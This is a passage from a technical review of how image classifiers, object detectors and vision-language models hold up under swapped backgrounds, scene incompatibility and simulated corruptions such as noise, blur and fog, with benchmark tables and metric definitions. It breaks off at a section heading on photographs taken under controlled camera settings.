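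The gap was 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for five trained only on images from the nine classes. Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, repeated the test with other networks, using the 89% of images in which the surroundings fill more than 30% of the picture. The table combines some results from both studies:

| Study | Model | Ordinary photographs | Same-class background | Random-class background | Gap in points |
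|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Xiao | ResNet-50, trained on nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Adhikari | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 95.9% | 89.6% | 83.8% | 5.8 |
| Adhikari | EfficientNet | 95.4% | 86.2% | 76.8% | 9.4 |
| Adhikari | ViT-Base, a vision transformer | 96.5% | 89.3% | 83.7% | 5.6 |

The two ImageNet-trained versions of ResNet-50 differ by 7 points on same-class composites but have almost the same gap. This is some evidence that the gap measures something other than sensitivity to pasting.

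It is unclear why training on all of ImageNet makes the gap smaller. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations. Dividing the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and using 16 times as many training images from the same classes barely changed it.

### Backgrounds alone, and backgrounds that a network needs

Xiao and colleagues trained networks only on backgrounds, and these networks classified 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. A small part of this accuracy may come from the size and shape of the box covering the object, which differ between classes such as insects and vehicles. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

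Xiao and colleagues also estimated how often a network needs the background to classify an image correctly. They counted an image as requiring the background if a network trained on ordinary photographs classified the original correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random-class background. About 35% of the test images met this criterion. But the same network's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.8% with same-class backgrounds, so pasting must account for some of the 35%. A conflicting background can also cause an error on an object that the network would recognise with no background. In only 3% of images, the network misclassified the ordinary photograph and its own background caused the error.

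For 87.5% of objects in the study, at least one of the available backgrounds led a network to predict the background's class. This is a worst case found by search, and an object counts even if nearly all the other backgrounds did no harm. For example, for 66.6% of non-insect objects, at least one insect background fooled the network. The most effective insect background fooled it on 52%, but few others came close. A ResNet-50 trained on the same nine classes classified 75.6% of objects correctly when the background was random.

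### Training on random backgrounds

If backgrounds mislead a network because they predict the label in training, then shuffling the training backgrounds should help. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on random-class composites and compared it with networks trained on other versions of the same images:

| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background only |
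|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Same-class composites | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Random-class composites | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |

The network trained on random backgrounds has almost no background gap, and on backgrounds alone it does little better than guessing. However, it scores 12.7 points lower on ordinary photographs than the network trained on them.

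Giving up the information in the background seems to account for only about 2 points of this 12.7-point loss. The network trained on same-class composites could still learn from backgrounds, yet it lost 11.0 points on ordinary photographs. Neither network had seen an unedited picture in training, which may explain most of the loss. Xiao and colleagues instead present the loss as a trade-off for robustness.

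More accurate networks may also reduce the problem without special training. Among the ImageNet-trained networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on every version of the test, including background-only pictures, and to have smaller background gaps. Their use of backgrounds had improved, but less than their use of objects.

### Backgrounds made by an image generator

GrabCut composites look crude, and their backgrounds come only from other ImageNet pictures. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator instead. One model outlines the object, another captions the photograph, and Stable Diffusion fills in everything outside the outline from a text prompt. The prompt can be the object's class name, the caption, or a request for a coloured or textured background.

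Another setting produces worst-case backgrounds by repeatedly adjusting the generator's internal numbers to increase the error of one ResNet-50. The table gives average accuracy on 1,000 images for three groups of seven models. EVA-CLIP is a later family of models based on CLIP.

| Background | ImageNet classifiers | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 77.4% | 91.7% |
| Prompted with class name | 94.7% | 81.6% | 91.7% |
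| Prompted with caption | 91.1% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Coloured | 83.4% | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| Textured | 81.6% | 58.9% | 80.1% |
| Optimised against ResNet-50 | 21.7% | 32.9% | 64.2% |

ObjectCompose mainly reports accuracy drops of 13.64% and 68.71%. Malik and colleagues calculated these relative to ImageNet-E, an earlier set of pictures with edited backgrounds, on which the classifiers were already a few points less accurate than on the original photographs. Relative to the originals, the ImageNet classifiers lost 16.2 points with textured backgrounds and 76.1 points with optimised ones.

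The 16.2 points still overstate the effect of an arbitrary change. Malik and colleagues tried several colours and textures and reported the prompt that lowered accuracy the most. They also chose photographs that the seven ImageNet classifiers mostly labelled correctly, so a new background could correct few errors. The caption row is a rough counterpart to Xiao's same-class control, since the new background should resemble the old one. Compared with that row, textured backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 9.5 points.

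The optimised backgrounds reduced the accuracy of the targeted ResNet-50 to 2.0% and that of the other six ImageNet classifiers to between 14.0% and 32.1%, so they exploit weaknesses that different networks share. But the optimisation does not limit what the background may contain. If it contains another recognisable object, a different label is not necessarily wrong.

CLIP's accuracy rose by about 4 points when the new background was generated using the class name as the prompt. Malik and colleagues suggest this happened because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts. Generated backgrounds can evidently contain clues to the label, so they are not neutral replacements for the originals.

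Malik and colleagues also checked whether an earlier editing method, LANCE, had altered the objects themselves. They masked the backgrounds in both the original and edited images, and accuracy was still much lower on the edited ones. Much of the accuracy drop on LANCE's images therefore came from changes to the objects.

### How well the object and the scene go together

A new background may suit an object well or badly. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, put this on a scale and tested five object detectors along it. They first ran a detector over about 1.8 million pictures of 365 kinds of place to count which objects appear where. For an object $o$ and a place $p$, their compatibility score is

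$$\text{NPMI}(o,p)=\frac{\log_2 P(o,p)-\log_2\big(P(o)P(p)\big)}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

where $P(o)$ is the share of pictures that contain the object, $P(p)$ the share that show the place, and $P(o,p)$ the share with both. Suppose 10% of pictures contain a dog, 1% show a park, and 0.5% show a dog in a park. Chance alone would put a dog and a park together in 0.1% of pictures. The combination is five times as common as that, which gives a score of log₂ 5 / 7.64, or about 0.30. Zero means that object and place are unrelated, and the extremes are −1 and 1. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

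Zlotnikov and colleagues took 1,079 COCO photographs with one annotated object each and replaced the backgrounds with scenes of varying compatibility. The new scenes contained nothing that a detector would recognise. Compared with the original photographs, the detectors' output changed as follows:

| Detector | Missed objects | False alarms | All detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% |
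| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% |

The main failure was therefore missed objects rather than wrong labels. The increases are relative to misses on the original photographs, so a detector that originally missed 5 objects in 100 would miss about 16 after a 227% increase. False alarms fell partly because the new scenes contained no recognisable objects to trigger them.

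A detector can miss an object because it gives the right box too low a score, or because it never proposes the box. Zlotnikov and colleagues counted how often a detector proposed any box that overlapped the object well, however low its score. In the least compatible fifth of scenes, the detector proposed such a box 22.5% less often than in the originals, while the scores of the boxes it still proposed fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the score needed to report an object would therefore recover only some of the misses.

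Detectors did worse in the most typical scenes than in moderately typical ones. The number of objects with a proposed box fell by 3.6% in the middle fifth of the compatibility scale and by 9.9% in the most compatible fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn detailed expectations about familiar combinations, such as the object's usual size, lighting and position, and that a pasted object violates them.

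They found the same pattern in unedited photographs, which that explanation would not predict. They ranked 36,335 objects in COCO photographs by compatibility with the scene. Compared with the middle fifth, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible fifth. However, these groups contain different objects. Objects in their usual places may be smaller or more crowded together, like cutlery in a kitchen, so the unedited photographs do not isolate the effect of context.

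### Animals in common and uncommon places

The best-known test of classifiers on unedited photographs is CounterAnimal, which compares animals of the same class in different surroundings. To build it, Wang, Lin and colleagues (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, 2024) collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed unclear pictures by hand and labelled each background with a category such as snow, grass, water or sky.

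They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION images, on every group. If its accuracy for an animal varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds, they kept the background with the highest accuracy as the "easy" group and the one with the lowest as the "hard" group. This left 45 animals and 13,100 photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

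| Model | Training images | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, filtered web images | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
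| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered data lost less accuracy, while more web data alone did not reliably help. ImageNet-trained models generally lost less accuracy than CLIP models, and the project's web page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, describes them as "more robust than CLIPs". This result contradicts earlier comparisons, which mostly used test sets designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models.

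CounterAnimal has the opposite bias. The selection guarantees a large drop for the model used to make it, and models with similar training probably share some of that model's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it on the grounds that they wanted to find the features that mislead CLIP in particular. That is a good reason to build such a test, and other CLIP models also lose accuracy, so the selected pictures are not hard for just one network. But the selection makes CounterAnimal a poor basis for ranking CLIP against ImageNet models. The difference between their drops also depends on which models one compares. The DataComp model and ConvNeXt-L have nearly equal accuracy on the easy group, and their drops differ by less than 2 points.

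A second dispute is whether the backgrounds cause the drops at all. A flamingo's shape changes along with its surroundings, because it flies in the sky and usually stands in water. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, masked out the backgrounds and found that two CLIP models still scored about 10 and 6 points lower on the hard group. The remaining gaps must come largely from the animals' appearance, such as their pose, size or lighting.

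*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined individual errors. Its method divides an image into regions of similar content, blocks CLIP from using each region in turn, and records how much the match between the image and the predicted label weakens. An error counts as background-driven if the regions that matter most lie outside the animal. A CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard group, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. On these figures, background-driven errors explain between 1 and 2 points of the 14.5-point difference. In most errors, the model confused similar classes, such as labelling a jaguar as a cheetah.

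This method may miss some of the background's influence. If a cat's spots fit two species about equally well, snow in the background could determine which label the model picks, even though most of the evidence for either label comes from the cat. The method would then count the error as a confusion between similar animals. The low percentages show that CLIP rarely ignores the animal, but the background may still change its answer more often than these figures indicate.

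Agarwal and colleagues also found a large effect when they changed the backgrounds. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object into 20 settings, including a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. It barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. According to the 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, people gave the edited pictures an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object. But the study compared edited pictures with unedited ones and had no control like Xiao's same-class composites, so some of the 23.8-point drop may come from the editing.

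### When context is evidence

These experiments treat reliance on the background as a weakness. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, argue, however, that context is often necessary. Their examples include a photograph of a dog that is almost impossible to identify without seeing its owners, and a spectacled bear whose surroundings help to identify it because its facial markings are partly hidden. They criticise dismissing frequent combinations of object and background as "spurious correlations", since many reflect where things are actually found.

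Janouskova and colleagues also cite an experiment that used separate classifiers for objects and backgrounds. The background classifier correctly labelled nearly 75% of the ImageNet pictures that the object classifier got wrong. This suggests that context contains information that a crop of the object lacks. However, a background with the object removed can still reveal the object's size and position, and in their own tests they found that a hole in the shape of the object can help a classifier considerably.

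*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives examples in which context helps a classifier and others in which it can mislead one. It shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, which a classifier could easily take for a snow leopard. A picture of a dolphin on the moon, made by ChatGPT, illustrates that generated images can put any object in any place. In two further examples, CLIP chose from a short list of labels. It labelled a tight crop of a car as a plug but recognised the car in the full picture. It recognised an apple in a crop with 99% confidence, but labelled the full picture as a tennis ball with 89% confidence.

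Whether using context is an error therefore depends on how clearly the object is visible and whether its usual surroundings will remain typical. A classifier that identifies a half-hidden bear from the forest around it is making a reasonable guess, though it will sometimes be wrong. The tennis ball is harder to defend, because the apple alone was enough for the correct answer. Most of Xiao's composites are closer to the apple, since they contain objects that people can usually recognise, so a label that changes with the background can fairly be counted as an error. But a network that needs the background to classify some ordinary photographs is not necessarily faulty. Xiao and colleagues note that people also use context, particularly when an object is blurred or distorted.

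Janouskova and colleagues conclude that classifiers should not simply learn to ignore backgrounds. They propose classifying the object and the full image separately and then choosing between the two answers, so that context can help identify an obscured bear without causing a clearly visible apple to be classified as a tennis ball.

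## Simulated noise, blur and weather

Pasted objects and new backgrounds can mislead a classifier by adding evidence for a wrong label. Noise, blur and fog degrade the object and its surroundings together, usually without adding such evidence, so they test how much a classifier depends on details that people don't need. Researchers mostly simulate these changes, because a program can damage thousands of labelled photographs in the same way without changing their content.

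### How ImageNet-C is made

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, in four groups, to ImageNet's validation images. Each type has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 corrupted versions.

Some of the programs follow the physics quite closely. Light reaches a camera sensor in separate particles, and the number that arrives varies by chance. If a pixel receives 100 particles on average, the count typically varies by about 10, or 10%. In dim light, a pixel that averages 4 particles typically varies by about 2, or 50%, which helps explain why night photographs look grainy. To imitate this variation, called shot noise, the program draws a random count for each pixel, with an average set by the pixel's original brightness. To imitate motion blur, the program averages each pixel with its neighbours along a line, as if the camera had moved during the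 exposure.

To simulate fog, the program generates a new cloudy texture for each photograph and lays it over the image. It uses the diamond-square algorithm, which fills in a grid by repeatedly averaging neighbouring points and adding smaller and smaller random amounts.

The table shows the average error of AlexNet (a convolutional network from 2012) and the later ResNet-50 over the five severities of each of the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50's errors are calculated from its published ratios to AlexNet's.

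| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original photographs | | 44% | 24% |
| Noise | Gaussian | Grain in low light | 89% | 71% |
| Noise | Shot | Chance variation in the light itself | 89% | 73% |
| Noise | Impulse | Stray wrong pixels from bit errors | 92% | 77% |
| Blur | Defocus | A lens out of focus | 82% | 62% |
| Blur | Frosted glass | A view through frosted glass | 83% | 74% |
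| Blur | Motion | A camera moving quickly | 79% | 61% |
| Blur | Zoom | A camera rushing towards the object | 80% | 64% |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 87% | 68% |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 83% | 62% |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 82% | 54% |
| Weather | Brightness | Changes in daylight | 57% | 32% |
| Digital | Contrast | Unusual lighting or object colours | 85% | 61% |
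| Digital | Elastic | Stretching of small regions | 65% | 55% |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution picture | 72% | 55% |
| Digital | JPEG | Heavy file compression | 61% | 47% |

ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76% to an average of about 39% across all the corruptions. Not all of that drop is brittleness, because at the highest severities, which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as "pulverizing", some photographs may no longer show enough for anyone to name the object. ImageNet-C has no human scores to identify those images.

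The corruptions also overlap slightly. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture in the noise group has a little compression damage too.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because testing a network on a kind of noise it was trained on reveals little about how it would perform on a new kind. They supply four extra corruptions for developers to tune their models on: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and altered colour saturation.

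### Two scores that can disagree

Impulse noise is much harder than a change of brightness, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model's errors with AlexNet's on the same corruption. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of model $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. A score of 100% matches AlexNet, and lower is better.

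A model can get a good mCE simply because it makes few errors on any kind of image. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each model's error on the original photographs:

$$\text{relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Suppose a model's errors at the five severities of fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The corruption error is the ratio of the summed errors, 250/395, or 63%. If the model's error on the original photographs is 24% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, fog adds a total of 250 − 5 × 24 = 130 points to the model's errors and 395 − 5 × 43.5 = 177.5 points to AlexNet's. The relative score is 130/177.5, or 73%.

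A second model might get 40% of the original photographs wrong and have errors of 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65% in the fog. Its corruption error is worse than the first model's, at 275/395 or 70%, but its relative score is far better, at 75/177.5 or 42%. It makes more mistakes in total, but the fog causes fewer of them. The model with fewer total mistakes is the better choice for a foggy harbour, while the relative score is more useful for studying how much harm the fog itself does.

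But the relative score favours models that are inaccurate even on clean images. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 labels is wrong 99.9% of the time with or without fog, so it gets a perfect relative score of zero.

### From AlexNet to larger networks

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks trained on ordinary ImageNet images. These results date from 2019:

| Network | Error on original photographs | mCE | Relative mCE |
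|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, while the relative score got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness had barely changed, and that mCE fell mostly because accuracy in general had improved. The corruptions add about 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 37 to ResNet-50's.

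That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet started at 56.5% accuracy and lost about 63% of it, whereas ResNet-50 started at 76.1% and lost about 49%, so robustness did improve relative to the original accuracy. ResNet-50 was also much more accurate on the corrupted images, which is what a user would notice.

The larger and more densely connected networks improved on both scores. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on the original photographs but has a lower mCE. ResNeXt-50 is only 1 point more accurate than ResNet-50 on the originals, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower. Accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore does not fully predict accuracy on damaged ones, even among networks trained on the same images.

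A mean over 15 corruptions can also hide opposite trends. Brightness changes lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 8 points, a clear improvement on AlexNet's 13, but elastic distortion lowered it by 31 points, compared with only 21 for AlexNet. ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105% averages over these differences, so it looks as if little changed between the two models.

### Labels that change from frame to frame

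ImageNet-P, the companion to ImageNet-C, measures whether predictions stay the same under very small changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of change. In one, the picture slides from right to left by one pixel per frame. In others, it slowly rotates, tilts, grows brighter or fills with snow. Every frame still looks like a good photograph, so the label is much less in doubt than with ImageNet-C.

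For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the flip probability is

$$\text{flip probability}=\frac{K}{m(n-1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of times that a frame's label differs from the label of the frame before it, and $m(n-1)$ is the number of comparisons. If the label in a 31-frame sequence goes from "toucan" to "pelican" and later back again, there are 2 flips in 30 comparisons, or 6.7%. In the noise sequences, each frame has its own random noise, so the formula compares every frame with the clean image instead of with the frame before.

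This probability is what earlier sections call the flip rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich use "flip rate" for its ratio to AlexNet's flip probability. Converting ResNet-50's ratios back into probabilities gives these results for six of the ten changes:

| Change | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 30% | 17% |
| Change of scale | 24% | 11% |
| Rotation | 13% | 7% |
| Snow | 12% | 8% |
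| Sliding by one pixel | 11% | 5% |
| Brightness | 5% | 3% |

At 5% per step, ResNet-50's label changes about 1.5 times on average while a picture slides 30 pixels. Azulay and Weiss, a separate group using a different procedure, found a similar rate of 6% in the same kind of network when they moved a crop window by one pixel.

ResNet-50's flip probability, averaged over the ten changes, is 58% of AlexNet's. This improvement is larger than the one in mCE, but it applies mainly to the top label. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much the five highest-ranked labels change order between frames, and ResNet-50's result was 78% of AlexNet's.

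A classifier that is more accurate on corrupted images is not always more stable under small changes. VGG-19 makes more errors than ResNet-18 on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, but its predicted label changes less often across the slightly altered images in ImageNet-P.

### Vision-language models and the odd effects of severity

VLM-RobustBench, which Saxena and colleagues published in March 2026, extends this approach to vision-language models. It has 42 edits at three severities each and 7 that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, for 133 settings in total. The first version covers 11 open models from four families and reports two of them, both reasoning versions, separately. A later version, presented at the ICML conference, covers 15 models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same main results.

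The task is to answer multiple-choice questions about pictures, and a model can often guess the answer from the question alone. On MMBench, the nine main models average about 88% accuracy with the picture and 41% without it, so an edit that destroyed all useful information in the picture would lower accuracy by about 47 points.

The table shows the average loss in points on MMBench for two of the families:

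| Edit | Qwen3-VL, weak | Qwen3-VL, strong | InternVL3.5, weak | InternVL3.5, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| "Upsample" | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |

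Saxena and colleagues stress that how severe a corruption looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is for models. Across the nine models, weak frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points, while darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered them by 1.6. The 1.6 may be too low, since their breakdown by family gives 4.0 for the Qwen models, which generally resist corruption well. But the result for strong JPEG compression also supports this claim, since it lowered scores by less than one point for both families in the table.

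Darkening an image by multiplying every pixel value by 0.1 may do little harm because the ratios between the values stay almost the same, so the shapes remain in the data even if a person can hardly see them.

Glass blur does more damage at the weak setting than at the strong one. The usual program for this effect swaps neighbouring pixels at random and also smooths the picture. Saxena and colleagues list only one setting for it, the amount of smoothing, which rises with severity. If the amount of swapping stays constant, the weak version looks the most jagged because it has the least smoothing. The reversal would then come from the severity scale as much as from the models.

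They propose instead that such edits disturb the small square patches that most of these models divide a picture into. Noise and darkening leave each patch's layout intact, whereas glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange it. This explanation fits much of the table, but they did not test it directly.

The largest losses, up to 33.9 points, come from the edit called "upsample". The published settings list enlargement factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 but do not specify whether the program then crops the picture to its original size. If it does, a factor of 6 leaves only 1/36 of the scene, and a person would fail many of the questions too. If it doesn't, all the content remains, and many models would largely undo the enlargement by rescaling the picture to a standard size, which would make a loss of 30 points hard to explain. Cropping therefore seems more likely, and the 33.9-point loss is weak evidence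 of brittleness until someone checks the edited pictures.

Elastic distortion is better evidence. Classifiers lose 23 to 29 points at the strong setting, though the stretching may make some details unreadable for people.

Some of the on-off edits can also change the correct answer. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1 and mirroring them by 6.9. But mirroring a picture changes the correct answer to a question about which of two objects is on the left, and inverting colours can change the answers to questions about colour. Saxena and colleagues scored every edited picture against the original answer, so these drops overstate the models' errors by an unknown amount.

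At the weakest setting, the edit lowered the model's accuracy by at most one point in 304 of 378 model-edit pairs, and by more than ten points in only 2. At the strongest setting, the drop was at most one point in 94 pairs and more than ten points in 38. These results suggest that the models tolerate most everyday damage but fail badly on a few kinds.

Saxena and colleagues also report that in 30% of the severity series on MMBench, accuracy did not fall steadily as the edit got stronger. This is not very surprising, because the test has only 869 questions and one extra correct answer at a stronger level is enough to count as a reversal. When an edit barely affects a model, such reversals will happen by chance.

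A small loss can be misleading, because a model that hardly uses the picture will look robust to any damage done to it. On the second set of questions, MMMU-Pro, which covers professional-level subjects, removing the picture altogether lowers the models' scores by an average of only 12 points. Strong "upsample" lowered them by about 9 points there and 31 on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues divide each loss by the benefit that a model gets from the picture. On that scale, the edit removed 73% of the benefit on MMMU-Pro and 66% on MMBench.

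### Tests of closed models

There is less evidence about the leading companies' models. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to computer-drawn scenes and tested ten models through online services in September 2026. The questions were about geometry and physics, such as whether a stack of blocks would tip over. Each model answered five questions about each of 680 images, first without noise and then at three noise levels.

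The strongest noise lowered accuracy least for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.1 percentage points) and most for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (6.1 points). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.1 points and xAI's Grok 4.6 lost 2.4. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell slightly at each noise level, from 62.4% to 56.2% overall, which suggests a real effect. Jawaid and colleagues advise against using the differences for most of the other models as a precise measure of robustness, because they are so small. They used each provider's default setting for randomness in the models' answers, so some answers could have changed without any noise.

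Gaussian noise therefore does fairly little harm to these models on this task. But the study did not include blur, weather or distortion, and drawn shapes have clean outlines, which noise obscures less than it would fur or feathers, so the small losses don't show how the models would perform on noisy photographs.

*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, August 2026) applied blur, rotation, cropping and lower contrast to the pictures in chemistry and mathematics questions and tested closed models on them. On one chemistry set, GPT-4.1 fell from 85.1% to an average of 80.3%, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 58.0% to 53.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 58.5% to 43.6%.

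Several oddities make these figures hard to trust. Claude Opus 4.7 got none of the questions right on another chemistry set, even with undamaged pictures. Rehman and Shafique attribute this to an interaction between the model and that set of questions, but leave the cause open. On the set where blur and similar edits lowered Claude's accuracy by 15 points, cropping the picture from one side raised it to 68.7%. Most models' scores on that set are exact multiples of 1/94, which suggests a test of only 94 questions, but Gemini's are not, so it may have answered a different number. BRUCE gives some reason to suspect that closed models lose accuracy on damaged pictures, but little basis for ranking them.

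Jawaid and colleagues found that losses did not track accuracy on clean pictures. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier test of 14 corruptions on seven sets of questions similarly found only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy. The same review describes two studies of CLIP models that suggest the image-processing network influences robustness. One compared 84 models and found that the network's design strongly affects sensitivity to blur. The other found that corruption makes the numerical descriptions of different images more alike, both within a class and between classes. This makes it easier for CLIP to match an image to the wrong label.

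### What simulation leaves out

The formula for average-case robustness in the opening section weights each corruption by how common it is in the world. ImageNet-C, however, gives all five severities of a corruption equal weight, although mild compression is far more common than a picture ruined by snow. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adds another arbitrary weighting. An extra point of average error under brightness changes raises mCE 1.6 times as much as an extra point under impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors there. The mCE is therefore useful for comparing models on a fixed test, but it does not estimate how often a classifier would fail in use.

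Severity levels have no common scale either. Saxena and colleagues set theirs independently of ImageNet-C's, and their strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The strongest noise that Jawaid and colleagues used has a standard deviation of 40, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which would be about 0.16 on the 0 to 1 scale. "Strong noise" in one study can therefore be weaker than in another, so their losses are not directly comparable.

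RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness, used to enlarge ImageNet-C's pictures and crop them again before testing, although they were already the right size. When its maintainers removed this step in May 2022, the ranking changed. They also warned that models may have become overfitted to ImageNet-C. That can happen even if nobody trains on its images, because developers keep the methods that score well on it. Training images from the web may also contain similar damage, which complicates comparisons between models trained on them and people.

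Most of these tests apply one corruption at a time, whereas real conditions combine several. At dusk, a camera uses a longer exposure and amplifies its sensor's signal, so the picture can be dark, blurred and noisy at once. Separate tests may underestimate the combined effect. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four open vision-language models on blurred pictures combined with misleading text documents. For every model, the performance loss from both together exceeded the sum of the separate losses. Two kinds of image damage may not compound in the same way, but adding up the losses from single corruptions is not a safe way to estimate their combined effect.

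The programs also omit much of what they imitate. Real fog hides a distant lorry more than a nearby cyclist, but ImageNet-C's fog is a flat texture that does not vary with distance. Real snow settles on roads and roofs, so it changes the background as well as obscuring the view. RobustBench cites greater realism as one reason for adding a second set of corruptions, ImageNet-3DCC, but these are also simulated. A classifier that handles simulated fog could fail in real fog, or the reverse, and finding out requires real photographs.

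## Photographs taken under controlled conditions

ImageNet-C uses software to damage finished photographs. In a real camera, much of the damage happens earlier, while the sensor collects light, and depends on three settings. ISO sets how strongly the camera responds to light, so a high value brightens the picture but adds grain. Shutter speed is how long the sensor collects light. A 1/4-second exposure gives a bright picture but blurs moving things, while a 1/1000-second exposure freezes motion but gives a darker picture. Aperture is the size of the lens opening. A wide opening lets in more light but keeps only a narrow range of distances in focus.

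Auto exposure measures the brightness of the scene and picks exposure settings meant to produce a picture that looks good to people. If those settings let too much light reach the sensor, pixels in the bright areas hit their maximum value, and editing cannot restore the lost detail.

### The same picture at many camera settings

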